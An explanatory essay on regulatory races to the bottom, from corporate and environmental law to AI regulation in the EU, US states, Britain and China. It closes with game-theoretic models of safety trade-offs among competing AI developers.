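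Even so, Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, reads the evidence as broadly supporting Winter. She adds that company law has few effects on outsiders, because nearly all its costs and benefits fall on a company's shareholders and managers. Brandeis's complaint, unlike Cary's, concerned outsiders. The old limits on size were meant to protect workers, small traders and the public, who could not respond to weaker laws by paying less for shares. Winter's argument gives no reason to expect competition to protect them.

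Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete for charters. Loewenstein doubts that most of them try very hard. He argues that states wanting Delaware's business would have copied its specialist business court, which settles disputes quickly, but by 2000 few had even experimented with one. He served on the committee that recommended a new company code to Colorado's legislature in 1993, and he recalls that many of the committee's lawyers simply wanted a modern law. Romano replies that states can compete defensively. Most companies going public are incorporated in either their home state or Delaware, so a home state only has to keep its own companies from leaving. States have repeatedly revised their codes after losing local companies to Delaware, which suggests that they care about keeping them, even if no state is trying to replace Delaware.

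### Laxity is not the same as harm

Cary and Winter agreed that competition would make company law more permissive, but disagreed about whether that was bad. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, distinguished a race to laxity, which leads to looser rules, from a race to undesirability, which leads to a worse result by whatever standard one uses. Evidence that states are loosening their rules shows only a race to laxity, because the old rules may have been too strict.

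Governments can also race toward stricter rules. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which a large market with strict rules leads other places to tighten theirs. Carmakers had to meet California's emissions limits to sell cars there. Once they could, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere, and twelve eastern states announced in 1994 that they would adopt California's. Swire points out that this works for products but hardly at all for the way factories make them. California can keep dirty cars off its roads, but it has little power over smoke from a factory in Nevada.

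### The case for federal environmental standards

Regulatory competition matters more when states compete for factories than for charters, because a factory brings jobs and pollution to the place it moves to. In the United States early in the twentieth century, northern states hesitated to ban child labour because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

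From 1970, Congress also set national standards for air and water. The legal scholar Richard Stewart and others gave four reasons for national standards. Pollution crosses state lines, one national agency can handle complex science more cheaply than fifty state agencies, and environmental groups may have more influence in Washington than in state capitals. The fourth reason was that states setting their own standards might race to the bottom.

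In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz challenged that last reason. Swire reports that Revesz illustrated the argument he wanted to refute with two identical states. Each sets its pollution standard at the best level for its residents, say seven on a ten-point scale. One state relaxes its standard to win factories from the other, which relaxes its own to win them back. Both end up at four, with the same number of factories as before and dirtier air. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a federal minimum of seven would solve it.

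Revesz replied that no formal model supported this story. He relied on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state sets a tax on capital, meaning plants and machinery, and a standard for pollution. A lower tax or a looser standard attracts capital, which raises wages. Competition drives the tax on capital down to zero, but a state stops loosening its pollution standard when the extra wages no longer make up for the harm to its residents from the extra pollution. States whose residents care more about wages relative to clean air will accept more pollution.

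The model is a variant of one the economist Charles Tiebout proposed in 1956, in which people move to the town with the mix of taxes and services they prefer. In Oates and Schwab's model, capital moves instead. In both versions, competition leads governments to give people more of what they want.

### When a state accepts a harmful plant

Competition alone does not produce bad results. Suppose a plant would bring a state 10 in income and do 12 of harm there. The state refuses it because its residents would lose 2 overall. It should still refuse if a neighbouring state is ready to take the plant, because it is still better off without it.

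Now suppose the same plant does 6 of harm at home and another 8 in the downwind state next door. The first state still receives an income of 10, so it gains 4 and accepts the plant. But the total harm is 14, so the two states together lose 4. The downwind state may well be accepting plants that harm the first state in the same way. The joint loss comes from an externality, as with the extra net on the lake, and would occur even if the plant had nowhere else to go.

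Some failures do depend on competition. A state may have to compete with its pollution rules because it cannot compete with its taxes. Suppose a company will build one plant in either of two identical states, A or B, and that state law fixes the tax at 5 more than the plant's public services cost. A looser smoke rule would save the company 1 and do 2 of extra harm to the residents of the state that gets the plant. The company chooses the looser state, or tosses a coin if the rules are the same. On average, the residents then receive:

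| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| **A loose** | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Loosening the rule is the dominant strategy for both states, and both do worse than if they had both stayed strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Revesz rejected. It disappears if the states can change the tax, because cutting the tax by 1 is worth as much to the company as the looser rule, and residents lose only 1 instead of 2. The states would bid the tax down until the plant paid only for the services it used, and after that neither would gain from allowing dirtier air. The residents would lose the 5 to the company's owners but avoid the extra smoke. A common rule on smoke would also protect the air, and it would let the residents keep the tax.

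Market power can have a similar effect. Suppose a plant would bring a state benefits worth 10 and do harm worth 6, and a filter costing 2 would prevent 5 of the harm. If several states badly want the plant, its owner can refuse to fit the filter, because each state would rather gain 4 than nothing. A state could pay for the filter itself, but only if its officials know the cost and have the power to pay. Swire argues that companies tend to win such negotiations because they know their own profits better than a state knows the value of clean air. The company leaves if the state asks for too much, but if the state asks for too little, the company accepts and the state doesn't learn that it could have asked for more.

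Officials may also serve the company instead of the public. The income from the plant that brings in 10 and does 12 of harm at home may go to one company and a few hundred workers, who will notice it right away and remember who approved the plant. The harm may be spread thinly over a million people for decades. A governor can therefore gain votes and campaign money by approving the plant. Economists call this a public choice problem, and Swire thinks it is the main reason to expect weak environmental law. It would arise even if no other state were competing for the plant. Competition makes it worse because a company's threat to move is easier to believe than a threat to produce less, and because competition gives officials an excuse for weak rules.

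The bias can go the other way. A town may refuse a waste dump that the region needs, because the neighbours who would smell it know each other and organise against it.

Swire's reply restores only part of the old argument. Revesz was right that competition between states does not by itself prove harm. But his conclusion holds only if officials know the effects of every rule, pollution stays within the state, and governments do what voters want. Environmental law exists largely because these conditions often fail. Swire also objects that Revesz never explained why the two-state dilemma disappeared. It could not appear in Oates and Schwab's model, because the states in that model do not react to one another's choices. Federal rules would not necessarily do better, since national officials can also misjudge costs or give in to an industry. The case for federal rules is clearest where harm crosses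 state borders.

Kirsten Engel, another law professor, responded to Revesz in 1997 in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*. She argued that states' competition for industrial plants differs too much from textbook competition for the model's conclusion to hold, and she surveyed state officials about whether fear of losing industry affected their decisions.

### Two conditions for a regulatory race

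According to Romano, Cary and Winter both assumed, despite their differences, that companies seek the law they prefer and that states write law to attract or keep them. Any claim that governments are racing to lower their standards requires both assumptions to hold in a more general form. Firms must move, or decide where to invest, in response to the rules, and governments must set those rules to influence the firms' decisions.

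Neither condition follows from the other. A company may leave a strict state for cheaper electricity, and a legislature may weaken a law on AI because it decided the law was badly written. If both happened in the same month, they could look like a race even though neither was a response to the other. New York's laws of the 1890s are a better example of a race because, by Brandeis's account, companies were leaving for looser charters and officials loosened the law to keep them.

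Officials can also be wrong about what firms will do. If they relax a pollution standard to keep a plant that was never going to leave, only the condition about governments holds, and residents get dirtier air without any extra jobs. Swire suggests that a mistaken belief in a prisoner's dilemma may matter more than a real one, because voters punish officials' mistakes much less reliably than markets punish companies' mistakes.

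## Do governments lower standards to compete, and are they doing so over AI?

Legislators often have to guess whether a company that threatens to leave means it. At a conference in 2008, Barney Frank, then a senior US congressman, said that businesses fought new rules effectively by claiming the costs would force them to move. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux asked him whether Congress had any way of assessing those threats. Frank replied that legislators needed scholars' help with this kind of question. Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation* that she and the sociologist Bruce Carruthers then set out to learn what researchers already knew.

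### How often both conditions hold

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed studies of labour, environmental, corporate and financial rules. They found that the two conditions for a race, mobile firms and governments that write rules to attract or keep them, are rarely both met. More often, politics within each state or country led to different rules in different places, much as Tiebout's towns offer different mixes of taxes and services. Where rules did become more alike, governments had usually agreed to align them or had copied each other.

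Lamoreaux also came to think that scholars had overstated the most famous example, New Jersey's sale of corporate charters. In her view, they had generalised from a few north-eastern states that had stopped enforcing their antimonopoly laws by the early twentieth century. Other states kept enforcing theirs, and some did so more vigorously, especially on the plains, where farmers had more political strength. Brandeis may still have been right that New York loosened its law to keep companies, but the states as a group did not loosen theirs.

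Firms do respond to differences in regulation, so indifference to the law doesn't explain why races to the bottom are rare. Gray and Shadbegian's *When Do Firms Shift Production Across States to Avoid Environmental Regulation?* (2002) found that firms place a significantly smaller share of their production in states with stricter environmental rules. The effect varied widely, and firms with poor compliance records were the most sensitive.

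Rao, Yue and Ingram (2011), in *Laws of Attraction*, compared where Walmart builds stores in towns within 25 miles of a border between a state with a "right-to-work" law and a state without one. Under such a law, employees of a unionised firm need not join the union or pay dues. Walmart was more likely to propose stores on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open them there despite protests. Yet it faced little threat from unions on either side. Rao and colleagues think Walmart treated the law as a sign that local politicians would side with business if protesters tried to cap the size of its stores.

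This is good evidence that a firm responds to legal differences, because towns a few miles apart are otherwise much alike. It does not show that any state passed a right-to-work law to win stores. It also suggests that a state might gain little by changing a single rule if companies look at its politics as a whole.

### Do states follow each other down?

Pollution control allows a closer look at governments' motives. The US federal government sets many of the standards but leaves much of the enforcement to the states, so a state can be lenient without changing any law.

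Evidence that states respond to one another is not enough to show a race to the bottom. Suppose two competing states each inspect 100 plants a year. If one state cuts its inspections to 80, a competitor that is racing to the bottom will cut its own. If the first state instead raises its inspections to 120, the racing competitor will stay at 100, because its lighter enforcement now gives it an advantage. A state that follows its competitor in both directions is doing something else, such as copying policies that seem to work.

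Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this lopsided pattern in how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the lopsided way that a race to the bottom requires. Konisky reported in his doctoral thesis that some states weakened their enforcement under competition and others strengthened it.

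An average across all states could still hide a race among those most vulnerable to competition. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, Konisky (2007) looked separately at states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, and at states whose industries could easily move. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and its effect was modest. In several tests, the only states that responded to their competitors were the ones that should have felt the least pressure.

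Other studies have found a race to the bottom. The same paper describes work by the political scientist Neal Woods, who found that states reduced their enforcement of federal mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors', but did not increase it when it was weaker. A mine cannot move, but a company with mines in several states can choose which ones to expand.

In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement together and found the lopsided pattern in both. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) also found that competition with neighbouring states and economic peers helped spread laws that forbid a state's environmental agencies from setting stricter pollution limits than the federal ones.

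The change in Konisky's results is a reason not to treat the review by Carruthers and Lamoreaux as conclusive. Races to the bottom happen in some industries, and governments can compete by weakening enforcement without changing their written standards.

Several studies found that countries' treatment of workers tends to move with that of their competitors, and called this a race to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, objected that these studies did not separate responses to worsening conditions abroad from responses to improving ones. They tested whether countries treated workers worse after their export competitors had begun to do so, giving more weight to competitors that sold similar goods in large amounts. They found no evidence of a race to the bottom in data covering most of the world's countries over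 nearly three decades.

Working conditions did deteriorate in many countries during those years, so standards can fall while trade grows without export competition being the cause. The test did not cover competition for foreign investment, which is more relevant to where companies choose to build.

Competition may also stop governments from raising their standards, an effect called regulatory chill. It is hard to detect because researchers would have to identify laws that would have passed without it. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest testing for it indirectly, by checking whether countries raise their standards after their competitors do. If so, fear of losing business may have held them back. Chill is a more likely problem for AI than a fall in standards, since most governments had few AI rules to lower.

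### Large markets and copied laws

Competition can also raise standards, as Vogel argued when he described how California's car emission limits spread. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* supports him with data from many countries, finding that developing countries that export more cars and parts to markets with stricter emission limits tend to have stricter limits at home. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what states' industries spent on reducing pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994. They found that California had a minor influence at best. The two results are compatible if, as Swire argued, the effect works for rules on products but hardly at all for rules on factories.

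*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied similar reasoning to the European Union. Companies that want to sell in the EU must follow its rules, and many then follow them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. Once they have paid to comply, they may also lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on their competitors.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) listed five conditions for a government's strict rules to spread to other countries. The government needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which can go elsewhere. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to behave differently in each market. A global merger meets the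 last condition because the companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, but a feature that a company can cheaply switch off for European users does not.

Many states copy each other's laws. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, gives four reasons. A copied law has already been tried elsewhere, companies know how it works, they can operate across state lines more easily, and the federal government is less likely to override a state whose law resembles everyone else's. His main example is the limited liability company, which Wyoming created in 1977. Its owners are taxed like partners but protected from the firm's debts. The federal tax authority accepted it in 1988, and eighteen states had adopted it by 1992 and all fifty by 1996.

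Magnuson describes copying as the dominant strategy in a game where each state can undercut the others, copy them or improve on them. But in the table he uses, a state whose neighbour improves its law does equally well by copying the common rule or by improving its own. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both states to improve their laws, though each would do better if both copied. The article offers examples and a model rather than a statistical test, and other scholars have described the spread of the same business form as a race to the bottom or to the top.

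### Who could escape an AI law by moving?

A law tied to market access applies to anyone who sells in a place, while a law tied to location applies to what a company does there. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer 10 a year and moving its laboratory abroad would cost the equivalent of 6 a year. If the rule applies to laboratories in the country, the developer saves 4 a year by moving. If it applies to models sold in the country, moving saves nothing. The developer can avoid the rule only by giving up its customers there, which makes sense only if they bring in less than 10 a year in profit before the cost of testing.

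The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned law, but two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta did withhold from the EU a model that could process images, complaining that the rules there were unpredictable. Companies can therefore respond to strict rules by selling less in that market, but they lose revenue when they do.

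While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that parts of the Act would spread abroad, both through companies' products and through other countries' laws. South Korea has since passed a broad AI law with special duties for "high-impact" systems. But the prediction depends on the EU staying willing to enforce strict rules, and in 2026 it delayed some of them.

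The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), companies now have until December 2027 to comply with some of the rules for these systems and until August 2028 to comply with the rest. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. The same amendment added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

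The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. In 2025, executives from more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the US government was also pressing the EU to relax its technology rules. Moving from Paris to San Francisco would not have freed a company from the rules, which covered any high-risk system sold in Europe. Competition still mattered, because European officials worried about falling behind the United States and China, but their concern was mostly how well European companies could grow under the rules.

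The EU did not postpone its duties on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, test them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Governments can also compete through weak enforcement, so how the Commission uses these powers will be better evidence of a race than the text of the law.

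### American states and the federal government

The clearest case of a threat to leave comes from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that moving would not exempt developers, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, but he also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

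Newsom may have feared losing some of them, and a governor can act on such a fear even if it is mistaken. But in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California therefore regulated frontier AI more than it had before the threats, though less than its legislature had wanted. This could be regulatory chill or ordinary lobbying by an important local industry.

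New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, that would have forbidden developers to release models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that replaced much of it with language close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. New York weakened its bill, but it moved toward a rule that California had just adopted, as Magnuson's argument would predict. Complying with one set of duties costs developers less than complying with two, and they would have had to obey New York's law to serve customers there, no matter where their offices were.

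Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. Another law, from 2025, bars AI from providing therapy. Both laws protect people in Illinois, so a software company could not avoid them by moving its office out of the state.

Companies have also put money into elections. In 2025 investors and executives from the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who prefer light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's bill. Companies that could easily leave would have less reason to spend so much to change the law.

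The strongest pressure on these states comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. But in December President Donald Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which went further than most other states' laws. Magnuson expects federal governments to target outliers in this way. Trump had not softened his position by September 2026, when he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

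When the federal government tries to cancel both California's and New York's AI laws, neither state is lowering its own standards to attract companies from the other, so this is not a race between states. The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and slow the country down in its contest with China. A single strict federal law would address the cost of compliance equally well, and the argument about China does not depend on companies relocating.

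### Britain and China

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they worried it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill, and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later.

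The race-to-the-bottom model requires a government to have the second motive. Britain also has a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by launching its products there late. But the report came from unnamed party sources, and the government also wanted good relations with Washington. It lowered no existing standard, so if competition influenced the decision, the result was regulatory chill, in which a government holds back from making new rules.

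China has added rules while trying to catch up with American developers. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. In July 2026 new rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable some of their customisable agents.

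The Chinese government did relax the 2023 rules between the draft and the final version. For example, the draft required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version required them only to take steps to improve it. The government wanted its own industry to develop, and its companies could not reach Chinese users by moving abroad. Much of this regulation serves the Communist Party's control over information, so we can infer little from it about how strictly China would regulate the risk of a disaster. But it shows that a government can compete hard in AI and still impose rules that slow its companies' releases.

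### Training, data centres and internal use

Developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so they can more easily escape rules on training that depend on where the training happens. In 2025, for example, the photo agency Getty Images dropped a central copyright claim against the developer Stability AI during a trial in London because it could not show that the company had trained its model in Britain.

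In December 2024, the British government proposed letting developers train AI models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It argued that the existing law was leading developers to train their models elsewhere, and it wanted them to train in Britain. This fits a regulatory race more closely than any of the safety laws do, because the government proposed to loosen a rule with the stated aim of attracting an activity that could move between countries. Ministers backed away from the plan after musicians and writers protested.

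The EU tried to close the same gap by setting conditions for access to its market. Its AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble says this should apply wherever they trained the model. Market rules can therefore govern what companies do abroad, if the regulator can find out what they did there.

Data centres are more like the factories in the older debate, in that a company can choose among many sites before it builds but is tied to one afterwards. More than thirty US states offer tax breaks to attract data centres. Oates and Schwab's model predicts this kind of competition, in which states bid with taxes and don't need to relax their pollution rules.

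Easier permits may also attract companies to some sites. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was powering a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi regulators allowed temporary turbines to run for a year without a permit. As with Walmart's stores, this suggests that a company took advantage of differences between states' rules, but not that Mississippi wrote its rule to win the project.

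A state gains little in this competition by weakening an AI safety law. A developer that serves customers in New York has to follow New York's law whether its computers are in Texas or Virginia. A safety law that applied only to models trained or run inside the state would be an exception, because a developer could avoid it by building elsewhere.

Market rules are hardest to apply to models that a company uses only internally. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble also excludes some purely internal uses. China's 2023 rules do not cover models that companies develop without offering them to the public. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for months to help build its successor before these laws applied to the original model. California's SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to send state officials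 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

But California's power to regulate how companies use their models internally depends more on the companies being in the state. A developer that moves away must still follow the state's laws on sales if it wants customers there, but it may no longer be bound by laws on what happens inside its laboratory. If states or countries do start to compete by weakening rules on frontier AI, they are most likely to start with rules on training and internal use. Moving would still be expensive, since a developer needs its researchers, a large supply of electricity and permission to import advanced chips.

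### Fear of a rival state

A government may also weaken its rules because it fears that a rival state will gain an advantage. Suppose a testing rule would prevent harm worth 5 to a country and cost its companies 2. The government would normally keep the rule. But if officials also believe that the delay from testing would give a rival a military or economic advantage, which they count as a loss of 4, the total loss is 6 and they drop the rule. They would do so even if the law barred every company from leaving the country.

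This pressure requires different remedies from regulatory competition. A federal minimum standard can stop the fifty states from undercutting each other, but it does not reduce the fear of China, and that fear may keep the government from adopting one. Tying a rule to market access does not help either, because officials are worried about how strong their own companies are, not where they are located.

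The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and its December order against state AI laws said the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy. Companies have an interest in encouraging this view. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition from China when it asked the federal government to override state AI laws. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the policy comes from fear of a rival and how much from lobbying.

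Rivalry can also make rules stricter. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost a large part of its business there as a result, although the Trump administration later loosened some of the limits. A government trying to please companies that could move abroad would have had little reason to impose such controls. The United States imposed them because it was worried about China's power, though the same worry led it to oppose safety rules at home.

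Two rival governments could still race to the bottom if each relaxed its rules in response to the other, but this has not clearly happened between the United States and China. Washington has resisted new rules while Beijing has added them, and Chinese developers, unlike American ones, must register many of their services before release. American officials who assume that any safety rule would leave their companies more tightly regulated than Chinese ones may be making the same mistake as a state that relaxes its pollution standard to keep a plant that would have stayed anyway.

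## How were the models first applied to AI development?

Companies may fear a rival as much as governments do, and researchers put that fear into a formal model nine years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The first team to finish either succeeds or causes a disaster, and after that the other teams' work no longer matters.

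### How much safety can the leader afford?

Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, and every team receives 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing to that rival. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

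Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

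The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead, which is its lead divided by the enmity (D/e), or full safety if D/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

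When e is 0.5, both teams lose by racing. If both took every precaution, the leader would win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. In the race they can expect only 0.6 and 0.3. The leader would take every precaution if the follower did, since it would win anyway. But if the leader was fully safe, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. The follower would therefore have a reason to break any promise to take every precaution.

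A disaster hurts every team, much as overfishing hurts every family on the lake. The winner would suffer from its own disaster as much as anyone, so if the teams did not mind losing to each other, they would all take every precaution. They cut safety to beat each other, which is why the model belongs with the race to the bottom rather than the tragedy of the commons. Its most important assumption is that the first AI settles everything. The follower can therefore win the whole prize with a small cut in safety, whereas in an ordinary market the same cut might gain it a few customers.

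### More teams and more knowledge

In the full model, chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. When it is close to 0, almost any team can win by taking more risk, and the teams take no precautions at all. With μ set at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
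|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. When all teams know each other's capability, this happens because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own, which leaves the leader less room for safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

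Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. The teams are safest when they do not know even their own capability. When they know everybody's, a leader with a close rival gives up most of its safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish test scores for their new models, so they are closer to the last row of the table than to the first, although they keep quiet about models they have not released.

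Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams could lower their enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggested that teams merge, which would leave fewer competitors. They had less hope of changing μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but funders could favour lines of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

### What usually makes companies careful

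Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought the most likely reason was that companies in established industries have to pay for more of the harm they cause. This gives even a company that cares only about profit reasons to be careful. Customers who can recognise a dangerous product will pay less for it or buy something else, injured people can sue, and regulators can fine the company.

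Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, expected these incentives to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and its developers may not be able to predict how it will fail. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants in a court that uses biased software to estimate their risk of reoffending. A disaster could also cost far more than the company responsible could pay, and a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond what would bankrupt it.

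They also thought regulation might fail because developers can easily move to another country. This objection is weaker against laws tied to market access, like the EU's AI Act, than against rules on what happens inside a laboratory.

Competition adds to these problems by making speed more valuable. Askell and colleagues concluded that responsible development may be a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by taking less care. They deliberately defined the term to cover more than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company gains from carelessness whatever its rivals do. Their definition requires only that a company gain given what it expects its rivals to do, so it also includes a stag hunt among companies that distrust each other.

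Their analysis uses a table with the same two choices as the three games at the start. Let p be the probability that a company gives to its rival being careful. The company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone rushes and d if both rush. Cooperation therefore becomes likelier if companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from shared care (a), lose less when a rival lets them down (a higher b), gain less by letting a rival down (a lower c), or suffer more when everyone rushes (a lower d).

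In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a is 3, b is 1, c is 4 and d is 2, so the expected payoff from being careful is always 1 lower than from rushing, however large p is. Suppose customers learn to recognise the safer product. A company that rushes alone loses some of them, which might reduce c to 2.5. If both companies rush, customers have no safer product to switch to, so d stays at 2. The game becomes a stag hunt, and a company should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If the careful company gains enough of the lost customers to raise b to 1.5, the threshold falls to one-half. Trust makes a difference only after customers have changed the payoffs. In chicken, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, trust does harm because the best response to a careful rival is to rush.

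They wanted companies to reveal more about their intentions and actions so that others could trust them. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because that finding was about knowledge of capabilities. A company can in principle prove that it ran its safety tests without revealing how close it is to its next model, but in practice this is hard, since a test for dangerous abilities also shows rivals what the model can do.

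One example they gave was a promise that OpenAI made in 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." In the Oxford model, this would take the follower out of the race when its closeness to the leader was most dangerous. But OpenAI would have to agree that its rival was safety-conscious and close to success, and a company that wanted to keep competing could dispute either point.

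The argument depends most on the first mover having at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it might not. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that they often do better. The race may also have no finish line, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead, and one with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed. Askell and colleagues therefore described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

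This is the race to the bottom among firms, like the one between the couriers who cut their drivers' breaks. Harm to outsiders is an externality, as in the commons, but it does not affect the companies' payoffs unless customers, courts or regulators make it do so. Companies' interests can also conflict with the public's. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for the sellers but benefits their customers. An agreement among companies to be careful may help the public, but its benefit to the companies does not prove that it would.

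### When is speed worth the risk?

The only drawback of safety in the Oxford model is a slower finish, so a society that could choose for all the teams would always want more of it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, allowed that faster progress may be worth some risk. With little data on real AI races, they built a model in which two teams compete over several rounds. The teams share some revenue in each round, and the first to finish the last round wins a large prize. A careful team pays for its precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe team moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

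The teams belong to a larger population and tend to copy strategies that earn more. The model therefore predicts which strategies will spread without assuming that any team works out the best one.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the revenue. Suppose an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and each team earns 1 per round when both are careful and share the prize. If both are unsafe, each earns 1.5 times its chance of avoiding a setback. If only one is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, so it earns 3 times that chance, and the careful team earns almost nothing.

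| Chance of a setback | Both careful | Both rush | One rushes alone | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Rushing is dominant and better for both |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Stag hunt in which rushing spreads |
| 80% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Stag hunt in which care spreads |

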